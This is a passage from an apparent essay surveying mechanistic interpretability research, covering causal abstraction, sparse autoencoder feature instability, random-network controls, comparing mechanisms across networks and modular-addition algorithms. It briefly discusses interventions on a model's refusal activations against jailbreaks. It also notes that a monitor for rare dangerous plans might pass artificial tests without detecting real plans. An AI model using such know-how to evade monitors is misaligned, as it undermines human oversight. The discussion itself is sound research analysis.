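Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that the theorem is less damaging than it looks. They compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that physical systems trivially implement computations if implementation is defined loosely enough. Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept that a network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives a researcher control over the output. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour.

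In their view, a good explanation should predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike in the relevant way. If she does this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A map that works like a lookup table doesn't support that kind of prediction.

One of Sutter and colleagues' own results supports this reply. The complex map worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names hadn't occurred in its training data. Whether it generalises therefore depends on which kind of new input we test it on. Geiger and colleagues don't offer a general rule for this choice, and expect the right restrictions to differ between systems and tasks.

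Allowing only linear maps is a simpler restriction, but it isn't enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can connect two unrelated directions and make them look like one variable. There is still some reason for the restriction, since later parts of a network can easily read information that is stored linearly.

Suppose a language model stores the gender of a sentence's subject as g (-1 for masculine, 1 for feminine) and its number as n (-1 for singular, 1 for plural), and chooses between "is" and "are" using only n. A linear map can turn (g, n) into (g, n - g). For "the man", g and n are both -1, so the mapped values are -1 and 0. Replacing the first mapped value with 1, its value for "the woman", and then reversing the map gives g = 1 and n = 0 + 1 = 1, so the model writes "are". This makes gender appear to control the verb, although the model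 never uses gender to choose it.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a map for a real model, Pythia-1B, and it had a strong effect on the verb. This mistake is easy to spot because English verbs don't depend on gender in this way. Their second example is more worrying. In Llama-3.1 8B, they looked for a "carry the one" variable, which Mueller and colleagues had proposed in their benchmark as a plausible part of how the model adds two-digit numbers. For example, if the model is adding 27 and 64, replacing the variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

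Rotations couldn't produce this effect reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear map could. The researchers then ablated the two directions this map used. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they ablated random pairs of directions instead, accuracy averaged 99.1%. The model therefore seems to rely little on the supposed carry variable, although self-repair could have compensated for some of the damage.

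Stricter limits on the map might help. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, uses linear maps that can't make a vector longer. That limit would exclude the map in the gender example, which turns (1, -1) into the longer vector (1, -2). But Sutter, Yao and colleagues also prove that rotations, which never change a vector's length, can produce false variables under narrower conditions. Combining tests seems safer, since a swap can show that certain directions can control an answer, and an ablation can suggest whether the model normally relies on them.

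### Features that change with the random seed

If a circuit consists of features from a sparse autoencoder, the choice of features is another source of rival explanations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed for their initial weights.

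An autoencoder's features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the features of the two dictionaries as closely as possible. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7, both when they compared the weights that detect the feature and when they compared those that write it back. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight autoencoders.

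The overlap was even smaller, at 30%, for autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Autoencoders with more features generally overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. An older design that penalises the total strength of the active features produced more overlap than one that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

The features that appeared in only one autoencoder weren't just noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated description predicted fairly accurately when it would be active. Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words. Someone who had trained only the second autoencoder might not have known the first feature existed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a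 complete list of the features a model uses.

Leask and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that the features also depend on the size of the dictionary, and that another autoencoder can split a feature into more specific ones. Sparsity helps explain why features may keep getting more specific as dictionaries grow, with no natural stopping point. A small dictionary might represent a red car by adding "red" and "car", while a larger one might have a single "red car" feature. Both can rebuild the same activations, but the second is sparser because it uses one active feature instead of two.

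Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed, and checked how often each feature of one autoencoder reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, though most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

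The unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and they more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

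They also found that the unstable features of different runs occupy similar subspaces, meaning sets of directions made by combining a few basic ones. In three dimensions, for example, one autoencoder might learn the three axes while another learns the diagonal (1, 1, 1). The diagonal is the sum of the axes, but its similarity to each is only 0.58, so it wouldn't count as a match for any of them. In such cases, the subspace may be identifiable even if the individual features aren't.

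That may be enough to remove a whole group of related features, but it isn't enough to label any one of them. The subspaces are also large. The unstable features effectively spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, so knowing that a feature lies in this space barely narrows down its meaning.

### Interpretable features without training

A feature could be stable and easy to describe and still reveal nothing about what a network has learned. To test this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. One version had the weights from before training, and the others had random numbers of a similar size in place of the trained weights.

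The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other examples were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, descriptions of features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models, especially for the larger models. A control in which every token was replaced by fresh random noise scored close to chance, so the test didn't give everything a high score.

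This is probably because a random network still passes on information about its input. If the word "lion" always produces the same starting activations, later layers will usually retain some information about it, and an autoencoder can find a "lion" feature. The description of this feature is correct, but the network didn't have to learn anything to produce the feature.

In the trained models, however, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they represented more abstract properties. Features in the random models mostly kept responding to one or a few specific tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. They recommend using random networks as a routine control and measuring how abstract features are as well as how easy they are to describe.

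The result may also depend on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of chess models, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest a possible reason is that a particular concept usually appears only rarely in language, and this sparse pattern corresponds to meaning. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare.

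### Stating what remains open

When several explanations pass the same tests, researchers can make weaker claims and state exactly how weak they are. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to specify the estimand (the quantity they are trying to measure), the intervention class (the set of changes they allow), and the equivalence class (the set of explanations they can't tell apart with their evidence).

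Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. Suppose researchers find that activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse. This supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer causes it. To test for a causal effect, they can replace the activations h with other values h' and measure

effect = P(refusal | do(h := h')) - P(refusal)

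where "do" means that the researchers set the activations themselves. If the effect is large, changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. It doesn't follow that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks. A third question concerns a particular prompt that got past the model's safety training: what change to the activations would have made the model refuse it? Joshi and colleagues class this as a counterfactual question, and they think it needs stronger assumptions because it asks about a run that didn't happen.

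The equivalence class is the most useful part of the proposal for choosing the next experiment. If adding a direction makes the model refuse more often, the direction might represent "this request is harmful" or just "decline". To tell these apart, we could add the direction to a harmless request and ask the model whether the request is harmful. The first explanation predicts that the model will say yes, and the second does not. Until someone runs such a test, both explanations belong in the class.

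Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported, often because of terms such as "encodes" or "the circuit". They acknowledge that some of this is convention, since researchers use these terms in stronger or weaker senses.

Researchers often don't know what is in the equivalence class. Méloux and colleagues could count the surviving explanations of a network with six hidden units, but nobody can do this for a large language model. Mathematical results that narrow the class usually rely on assumptions about the data, for example that two concepts sometimes vary separately, and these may be hard to check. Describing the class as "any other explanation that fits our results" would be accurate but unhelpful. The proposal works better as a request to name a few serious rivals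 and say which experiment would distinguish them.

### Choosing the best survivor

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank the surviving explanations by their explanatory virtues, the qualities philosophers use to compare theories that fit the same data. Simplicity is the best-known virtue, and others include making precise predictions and explaining several phenomena at once.

Preferring simpler explanations works well against the most contrived ones. An alignment that needs an eight-layer neural network to translate between a model and a one-variable algorithm isn't simple once we count the translation as part of the explanation. Simplicity helps less when the candidates are similarly complex. Méloux and colleagues found that it couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that we should reject a completely different account of a network just because it uses one more unit.

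Simplicity also depends on the language we use. For network B, "OR but not AND" is shorter in the language of logic, while "count minus twice AND" describes the arithmetic more directly. Even if we could agree on a measure of simplicity, a trained network might not use the simplest algorithm. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn compact solutions, which gives some support to preferring simple explanations. But the trained skull network that Kumar and colleagues studied was much messier than the evolved one that drew the same picture, so this preference could mislead us in a particular case.

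Precision is a better guide here, because it leads to further tests. Once we write out the second unit's formula, the counting explanation correctly predicts that network B returns 1 at (0.5, 0.5). The logical explanation makes no prediction there unless we add a rule for inputs that are only half on. This is new evidence for the counting explanation, so we no longer need to choose it for its virtues alone.

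### Judging explanations by their use

A pragmatist might say that it doesn't matter if several explanations pass the same tests, as long as one of them is useful. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, two theories with different basic entities and identical predictions. Physicists can use either one to describe a satellite's motion without deciding which is the real explanation.

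In late 2025, Neel Nanda and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a version of this view for interpretability. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should start from an ultimate goal, choose a measurable proxy task where success would be a step towards it, and judge their methods by performance on that task. They should give less weight to internal measures, such as how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations or how highly descriptions of its features score. Heap and colleagues' results are a good argument for this, because some of those measures barely distinguish a trained model from one with random weights.

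Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy matters only if it carries over to the real goal. Two explanations can do equally well on the proxy and then perform differently on the goal, which is hard to anticipate without asking what else could explain the success. They point to probes built on autoencoder features, which can work well on one dataset and fail when the data changes.

Pragmatists can reply that they would test for this too, by using several proxies and deliberately changing the data. That is probably enough for many purposes. Users of a tool meant to correct a common mistake, for example, will soon find out whether it works. The approach is less reliable for a monitor meant to detect rare and dangerous plans, because its developers may have to test it on artificial examples. A monitor that has learned to recognise something peculiar to those examples would pass the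 same tests as one that recognises the plans themselves.

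## When do two networks have the same mechanism?

Explanations of two different networks are harder to compare than two explanations of the same network, because the networks have no parts in common. Suppose we swap network B's two hidden units, along with all the weights attached to them. The network still counts its inputs and corrects the count, but the second hidden unit now does the counting.

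The numbering of attention heads is equally arbitrary. A transformer adds the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so reordering the heads only reorders the terms of a sum, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, which can be ordered in 12!, or about 479 million, ways without changing the layer's output. "Head 3 in layer 5" therefore doesn't identify anything that two separately trained networks share. Even two heads that do the same thing can have different weights, because a change to a head's query weights can cancel a change to its key weights.

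Networks with a common ancestor are an exception. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared models with versions that developers had trained further. The similarity of their attention weights was 0.999 to 1.000, and shuffling the heads of one version reduced it to between 0.07 and 0.15. Someone who has found a head in a base model can therefore look for it under the same number in the chat version, but would still need to test whether it does the same job there.

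### A case or a sample

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes two reasons for studying a network. A researcher may want to understand that network for its own sake, as a doctor wants to understand a patient, or may use it as a sample to learn about other networks. The numbering problem matters only for the second purpose, but Trott thinks most circuit research has that purpose, since researchers hope to find circuits that recur.

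Circuit researchers rarely specify the population of networks that their sample comes from. A circuit in GPT-2 small might be evidence about other training runs of GPT-2 small, transformers of a similar size, or language models in general. This is a version of the reference-class problem in philosophy, since the same evidence can support a claim about one class and give almost no support to a claim about another. Network B is a fair example of relu networks that compute exclusive-or by counting, but a poor example of all relu networks with two hidden units that compute it, because Theiss and colleagues' training runs produced two families of networks.

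Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. A population of models would then be a range of values for these three. The models available for study aren't a representative sample of any such population, because companies and laboratories build them for their own purposes. Psychologists have a similar problem because they rely on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries.

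Trott argues that researchers would still need to generalise across models even if automated tools could soon find the circuits in each new one. They would then have a vast number of circuits and would need a way to say which were alike. This seems right, although such tools would make a theory of generalisation less urgent for someone who only wants to check one model before releasing it.

### Five kinds of correspondence

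Neuroscientists can't match two brains neuron by neuron either. They compare types of cell by their gene expression, function, activity over time and connections. Trott proposes five similar ways in which mechanisms in two networks can correspond:

- **Function:** components do the same job, wherever they are.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Development:** they appear at about the same point in training.
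- **Relations:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they occupy a similar region of weight space, the space of all possible settings of the weights.

Induction heads do well on four of the five criteria. They appear in models of many sizes, form at similar times in training and at similar relative depths, and work together with previous-token heads.

Two networks can correspond in one of these ways but not in another. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes small transformers trained on nested brackets, in which attention in layer 1 specialised in matching distant brackets. A network trained with another random seed reached comparable accuracy, but layer 0 specialised instead. The paper calls this a qualitatively different circuit. On Trott's scheme, we could say more precisely that the networks differ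 in position, while leaving open whether they also differ in function.

### When heads form, and where

Trott tested two of the five, position and development, on heads that attend to the previous token. The models were Pythia language models of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds of each size and 16 checkpoints of each model, mostly from early in training. Each model read sentences from ten English stories. A head's score was the average share of attention that each token gave to the one before it:

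R = (A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + ... + A(n, n - 1)) / (n - 1)

Here A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j, and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. A head that always attends only to the previous token scores 1.

For each model and checkpoint, Trott took the highest score of any head. This maximum rose sharply at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. The expected onset was between steps 512 and 2,000. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed such heads slightly earlier, and their scores rose more steeply and peaked higher.

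High correlations are fairly easy to get here, since any two curves that stay low and then jump between the same checkpoints will correlate strongly. But training lasted more than a hundred times as long as the heads took to appear, so the timing could have varied a lot.

The heads' position was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, they usually formed in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed, and there was little agreement across model sizes. Trott concludes that the timing of these heads is systematic but their location is not.

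In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found that head positions were more consistent. They trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small GPT-style architectures and matched heads across copies by comparing their attention patterns on the same prompts. For most heads, the best match was in a similar layer. This is compatible with Trott's results, because Bali and colleagues compared copies of the same architecture, while the disagreement in Trott's study was largest between architectures, and layers 3 and 4 are adjacent.

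However, not every head had a good match. In one eight-layer model, heads had an average similarity to their best match in the same layer of about 1.0 in layer 1 but 0.70 in layer 5. Training with weight decay, which keeps weights small, made heads considerably more consistent between copies. A claim about heads might therefore hold for one training recipe but not for another with the same architecture and data, which suggests adding the optimiser and its settings to Trott's three-part definition of a model instance.

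Both studies identify heads by what they attend to, as Olsson and colleagues did when they described previous-token heads as widespread. An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information, but not what it passes on or whether later components use it. Two heads could both attend to the previous token while one copies that token's identity for an induction head and the other adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Trott acknowledges this limit. The experiment shows that an attention pattern recurs on a consistent schedule, but ablation or patching would be needed to show that a causal role recurs with it.

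### Is function enough?

Trott largely accepts that two circuits are the same if they do the same thing, regardless of the other four kinds of correspondence. Function is probably the only strictly necessary condition, and different systems often achieve the same result in different ways, as they do in evolution. But it is still informative to learn that two circuits with the same function form at different times, especially if the difference depends on something like model size. Similarities beyond function also make it more likely that the circuits really are the same.

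Whether A and B have the same mechanism depends largely on whether we compare the functions of the whole networks or those of their components. If having the same overall function were enough, A and B would have the same mechanism on binary inputs, and circuit research would have nothing left to explain. If we compare the functions of the components, A and B differ.

Relations also seem more important than Trott's reply implies. Machamer, Darden and Craver define a mechanism partly by its organisation, so two networks whose components do the same jobs in a different arrangement would have different mechanisms. Time of development isn't part of a mechanism, because the argument from fixed weights applies to it as to the rest of a network's training history.

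Comparing the organisation of two circuits is hard because search methods can find different circuits in a single network. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D ... A B C". They ran an automatic search separately on common and rare tokens. Three runs for each model in each of five conditions produced 75 circuits.

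The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found for different groups of tokens looked specialised, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found for only one group usually helped with the others too. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on the same group gave different circuits. The researchers also trained small transformers to follow two different rules, depending on a cue, and their tests did detect that difference.

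Anyone who compares the circuits of two networks needs to know, as a baseline, how much the circuits found by two searches of the same network overlap. If that baseline is 60%, a 60% overlap between the two networks' circuits is no evidence that the networks work differently.

### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva propose a criterion that doesn't require describing the mechanisms first. In their terms, an interpretation is a high-level algorithm that explains a network, and any network it explains is an implementation of it. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

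Two interpretations can share an implementation without being equivalent. Network B passed the interchange tests for both "count minus twice AND" and "yes if OR is true and AND is false". A network C that has one unit for OR and one for AND, and subtracts the second from the first, implements the logical interpretation. But if each step must correspond to a single unit, C doesn't implement the counting interpretation, because neither of its units takes the three values that a count needs.

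Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples:

1. In each network, find components that don't affect its answers on the task.
2. Alter these components to produce variants of each network. The variants should have the same interpretation as the original, since the altered components played no part in the behaviour.
3. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their hidden activations.
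4. Take two variants of the first network and one of the second. Score 1 if the first network's variants are at least as close to each other as one of them is to the second network's variant, and 0 otherwise. Then do the same with the networks' roles reversed.
5. Repeat this n times, add all the scores to get s, and calculate the congruity, 1 - |s/n - 1|.

"Close" means that a linear map can turn either set of activations into the other with little error. If the two networks' variants are indistinguishable, each comparison scores 1 about half the time, so s/n and the congruity are both about 1. If variants are always closest to others from the same network, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0.

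The formula can fail to distinguish two networks whose variants are easy to tell apart. Suppose the first network's variants are all nearly identical, while the second's are scattered widely around them. Comparisons from the first network's side then always score 1 and those from the second's always score 0, so the congruity is again 1. Reporting the two success rates separately would reveal the difference.

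The method also needs networks with components that don't matter for the task. Both of network B's hidden units matter, so there is nothing to alter in step 2. If we compared B with an exact copy, every distance would be zero, every tie would score 1, and the congruity would be 0. This case is artificial because large networks have many such components, but a low score could mean that the sampled variants covered too few of the possible implementations.

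### Sorting, counting and completing names

Sun and Toneva tested the method on a case with a known answer. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and they wrote six solutions to it. Four sort the list first, and one of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate, a check that fails if a number occurs twice. The other two look for duplicates without sorting.

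They compiled each solution into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Variants of the same solution had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting solutions and 0.01 between the sorting solutions and the other two. The score therefore reflected how closely the algorithms were related, even between networks of very different sizes. But the training pushed each variant to reproduce its solution's intermediate steps, which may have made the activations more alike than in networks that learned the same algorithm independently.

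Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name task, for which earlier studies had reported different circuits in the two families. They made ten variants of each model by changing heads outside the known circuits, and ran them on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva couldn't explain why two Pythia models scored unexpectedly high with a GPT-2 model.

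This result agrees with the earlier studies, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. Models in the same family also share training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithms they use. A stronger test would include two models from one family that complete names using different algorithms, or two from different families that use the same one.

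### What similar activations can show

The method assumes that networks have similar activations if and only if they have the same mechanism. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. It studies linear networks with one hidden layer, which are simple enough that one can describe every set of weights that solves a task. Across many of these solutions, the hidden activations can be almost anything. In one solution, the activations for the different inputs form the shape of an elephant when plotted as points, and the output is still correct.

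They also used linear maps to predict one network's activations from another's. How well this worked depended mainly on what kind of solution each network had found, and only slightly on whether the two computed the same function. Some solutions keep information that the task doesn't need, and a linear map can't recover that information from a network that has discarded it.

Suppose we add to B a third hidden unit that copies x1 and has an output weight of zero. The mechanism is unchanged, but no map from the original two units can predict the new one, because each original unit has the same value for (0, 1) as for (1, 0), and the new unit does not. Conversely, if we keep B's hidden layer and change the output to the first unit minus the second, the network computes OR from the same hidden activations.

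Sun and Toneva's method partly guards against both problems. It would identify the third unit as irrelevant and vary it, and their theory applies only to networks with nearly the same outputs. But their proofs assume that a linear map can roughly recover each layer's activations from the output. Network B's hidden layer violates this assumption because the output is 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1), while the hidden activations are quite different. The proofs allow for errors in this recovery, but their guarantees weaken as the errors grow.

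*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that similar representations guarantee similar function, where "similar function" means that the representations preserve the same information about a task, not that the networks give the same output. The result seems to contradict the OR example mostly because of this difference in definition.

Activations can be a better guide when a network is robust to small random changes in its weights. Braun and colleagues proved that if a linear network is as robust as possible to such changes, the task fixes the pattern of similarities among its hidden activations. Their experiments with relu networks gave similar results. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods that favour small weights could have this effect, which is consistent with Bali and colleagues' finding about weight decay. It is unknown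 whether large language models are robust enough in this sense.

### How abstract to be

The criterion also needs a fixed level of description. Sun and Toneva prove that if any level is allowed, any two networks with the same outputs on a task count as equivalent, because we can describe both as a single step from input to output. If the description instead includes every detail of a circuit, only that circuit implements it. In their method, the researcher sets the level by choosing what to alter in step 2, because that choice determines which differences count as irrelevant.

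For network B, the options look like this:

| Description | Networks it fits | What it predicts about B |
|---|---|---|
| The exact weights, with numbered units | B and exact copies | Every output and the effect of ablating each numbered unit |
| The same weights, with units in any order | Also B with its units swapped | The same, but not which number each unit has |
| Count the inputs, then subtract 2 if both are on | Also larger networks that take these two steps | Outputs on binary inputs, and an output of 2 for (1, 1) without the correction |
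| Return 1 if exactly one input is on | Also network A | Only the outputs on binary inputs |

Each row covers more networks than the one above it and predicts less about any one of them. A and B have the same mechanism according to the last row but not the others. Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type always involves some convention, and the choice of row is an example. But once we have chosen a row, whether a network fits it is a matter of fact that we can test.

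The best choice depends on how we want to use the answer. Sun and Toneva hope that researchers can interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one. They suggest that for the name task, it is enough to study Pythia-160M instead of Pythia-2.8B. If the two are equivalent at the level tested, an account of the steps in the smaller model may well apply to the larger one. But someone who wants to ablate the heads that carry out those steps in the larger model would still have to find those heads.

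## Do networks trained on one task learn one algorithm?

Modular addition has become a standard test of whether separately trained networks learn the same algorithm. The task is to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. We add hours this way with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it has to learn from examples how the numbers are related. Researchers train it on some of the p² possible sums and test it on the rest.

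### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums for p = 113. It soon memorised its training examples, but it only learned to answer the other sums after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Nanda and colleagues concluded that the finished network works in three steps:

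1. For a few whole-number frequencies k, it represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p, and does the same for b.
2. It combines these using trigonometric identities, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) - sin(wa)·sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b - c)), added up over the frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b - c is 0 or a multiple of p, which happens only when c is the right answer.

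Suppose p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the answer is 1. At frequency k = 1, the first step gives (-0.90, 0.43) for 3 and (-0.22, -0.97) for 5. The second step gives (0.62, 0.78), which is how the network would represent the number 1. The scores are then:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | **1.00** | 0.62 | -0.22 | -0.90 | -0.90 | -0.22 |
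| k = 2 | -0.22 | **1.00** | -0.22 | -0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | -0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | **2.00** | 0.40 | -1.12 | -0.28 | -0.28 | -1.12 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer, but that answer's score is only 0.38 higher than the best wrong answer's. With both frequencies, the gap is 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more when p is large. For p = 113, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14, almost as much as the right answer, but -0.990 at k = 35.

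### Evidence from the original network

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in its scores, and 433 of its 512 hidden units mostly followed a single frequency. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the error. Keeping only those frequencies reduced the error by 70%, which suggests the rest of the output was mostly noise.

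Four more networks, trained with other random seeds, used the same algorithm with different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31. The three steps therefore applied to the new networks, but the list of frequencies did not, and neither would a prediction about the effect of ablating frequency 14. At a single frequency, this difference is only in labelling. In the table, the row for k = 2 contains the same scores as the row for k = 1 in a different order.

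The evidence is stronger for the form of the scores than for how the network multiplies the waves in the second step. Attention can multiply because it weights one quantity by another, but only two of the four attention heads seemed to do this, each at one frequency. The other two seemed just to amplify the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input numbers). The products at the other three frequencies apparently came from the layer of ordinary units.

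### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the "clock" and found a second one, the "pizza". They trained transformers for p = 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed so that every position always had the same weight. Fixed attention can't multiply a wave in a by a wave in b, but it can average the two embeddings:

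(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a - b)/2)·cos(w(a + b)/2)

The same holds for the sines, with sin(w(a + b)/2) as the last factor. The average therefore points along half the angle of a + b, or directly opposite, and its length depends on the difference between a and b. Relu units can then compute absolute values, since |z| = relu(z) + relu(-z). Because |cos t| - |sin t| is close to cos 2t, the network can use them to recover the full angle. The two algorithms give these scores:

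- Clock: cos(w(a + b - c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a - b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b - c))

For p = 7, the sums 4 + 4, 0 + 1, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all have the answer 1. At k = 1, the clock gives that answer a score of 1 every time, while the pizza gives it 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22. If two numbers are opposite each other, like 1 and 7 on a clock face, their average is at the centre and every answer scores 0. A pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, because each one gives low scores to the right answer for some pairs. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one frequency in a pizza network's embeddings, its accuracy was 33%, and with three it was 91%. A clock network with three frequencies still had 100% accuracy.

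They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. It should be close to 1 for a pizza, which uses only the average of the embeddings, and lower for a clock. To calculate distance irrelevance, they took the standard deviation of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a - b, averaged it over all differences, and divided the result by the standard deviation among all pairs. Distance irrelevance is low for a pizza because a - b affects the right answer's score. A typical network with fixed attention had a gradient symmetricity of 0.99 and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, while one with ordinary attention had 0.33 and 0.85.

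Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. Networks with mostly fixed attention learned the pizza algorithm, while those with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock, with a fairly sharp transition between the two. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number. Some networks near the transition may use the clock at some frequencies and the pizza at others.

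Many networks seemed to use neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that formed circles by a strict criterion. In others, the embeddings lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these largely unexplained. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that a model that adds numbers shown as images combines waves using trigonometric identities. Circles recur in very different networks, but these studies don't establish what share of networks has them.

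### Other groups

The numbers in modular addition form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining its elements, one element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. The 120 ways to shuffle five objects form another group, called S5, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda asked whether networks learn a version of the same algorithm for groups in general.

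Their answer uses representations in the mathematical sense. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying matrices. They proposed that a network scores answer c by

tr(ρ(a)·ρ(b)·ρ(c)⁻¹)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle wa, and each frequency gives a different representation. The trace of a rotation by θ is 2·cos θ, so the formula gives the clock's score, multiplied by 2. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a family of solutions, one for each representation, but that different networks learn different members of it.

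Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied their setup and came to a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on shuffles of five objects (S5) and 100 on shuffles of six (S6). A hidden unit in these networks adds a number that depends on one input shuffle to one that depends on the other.

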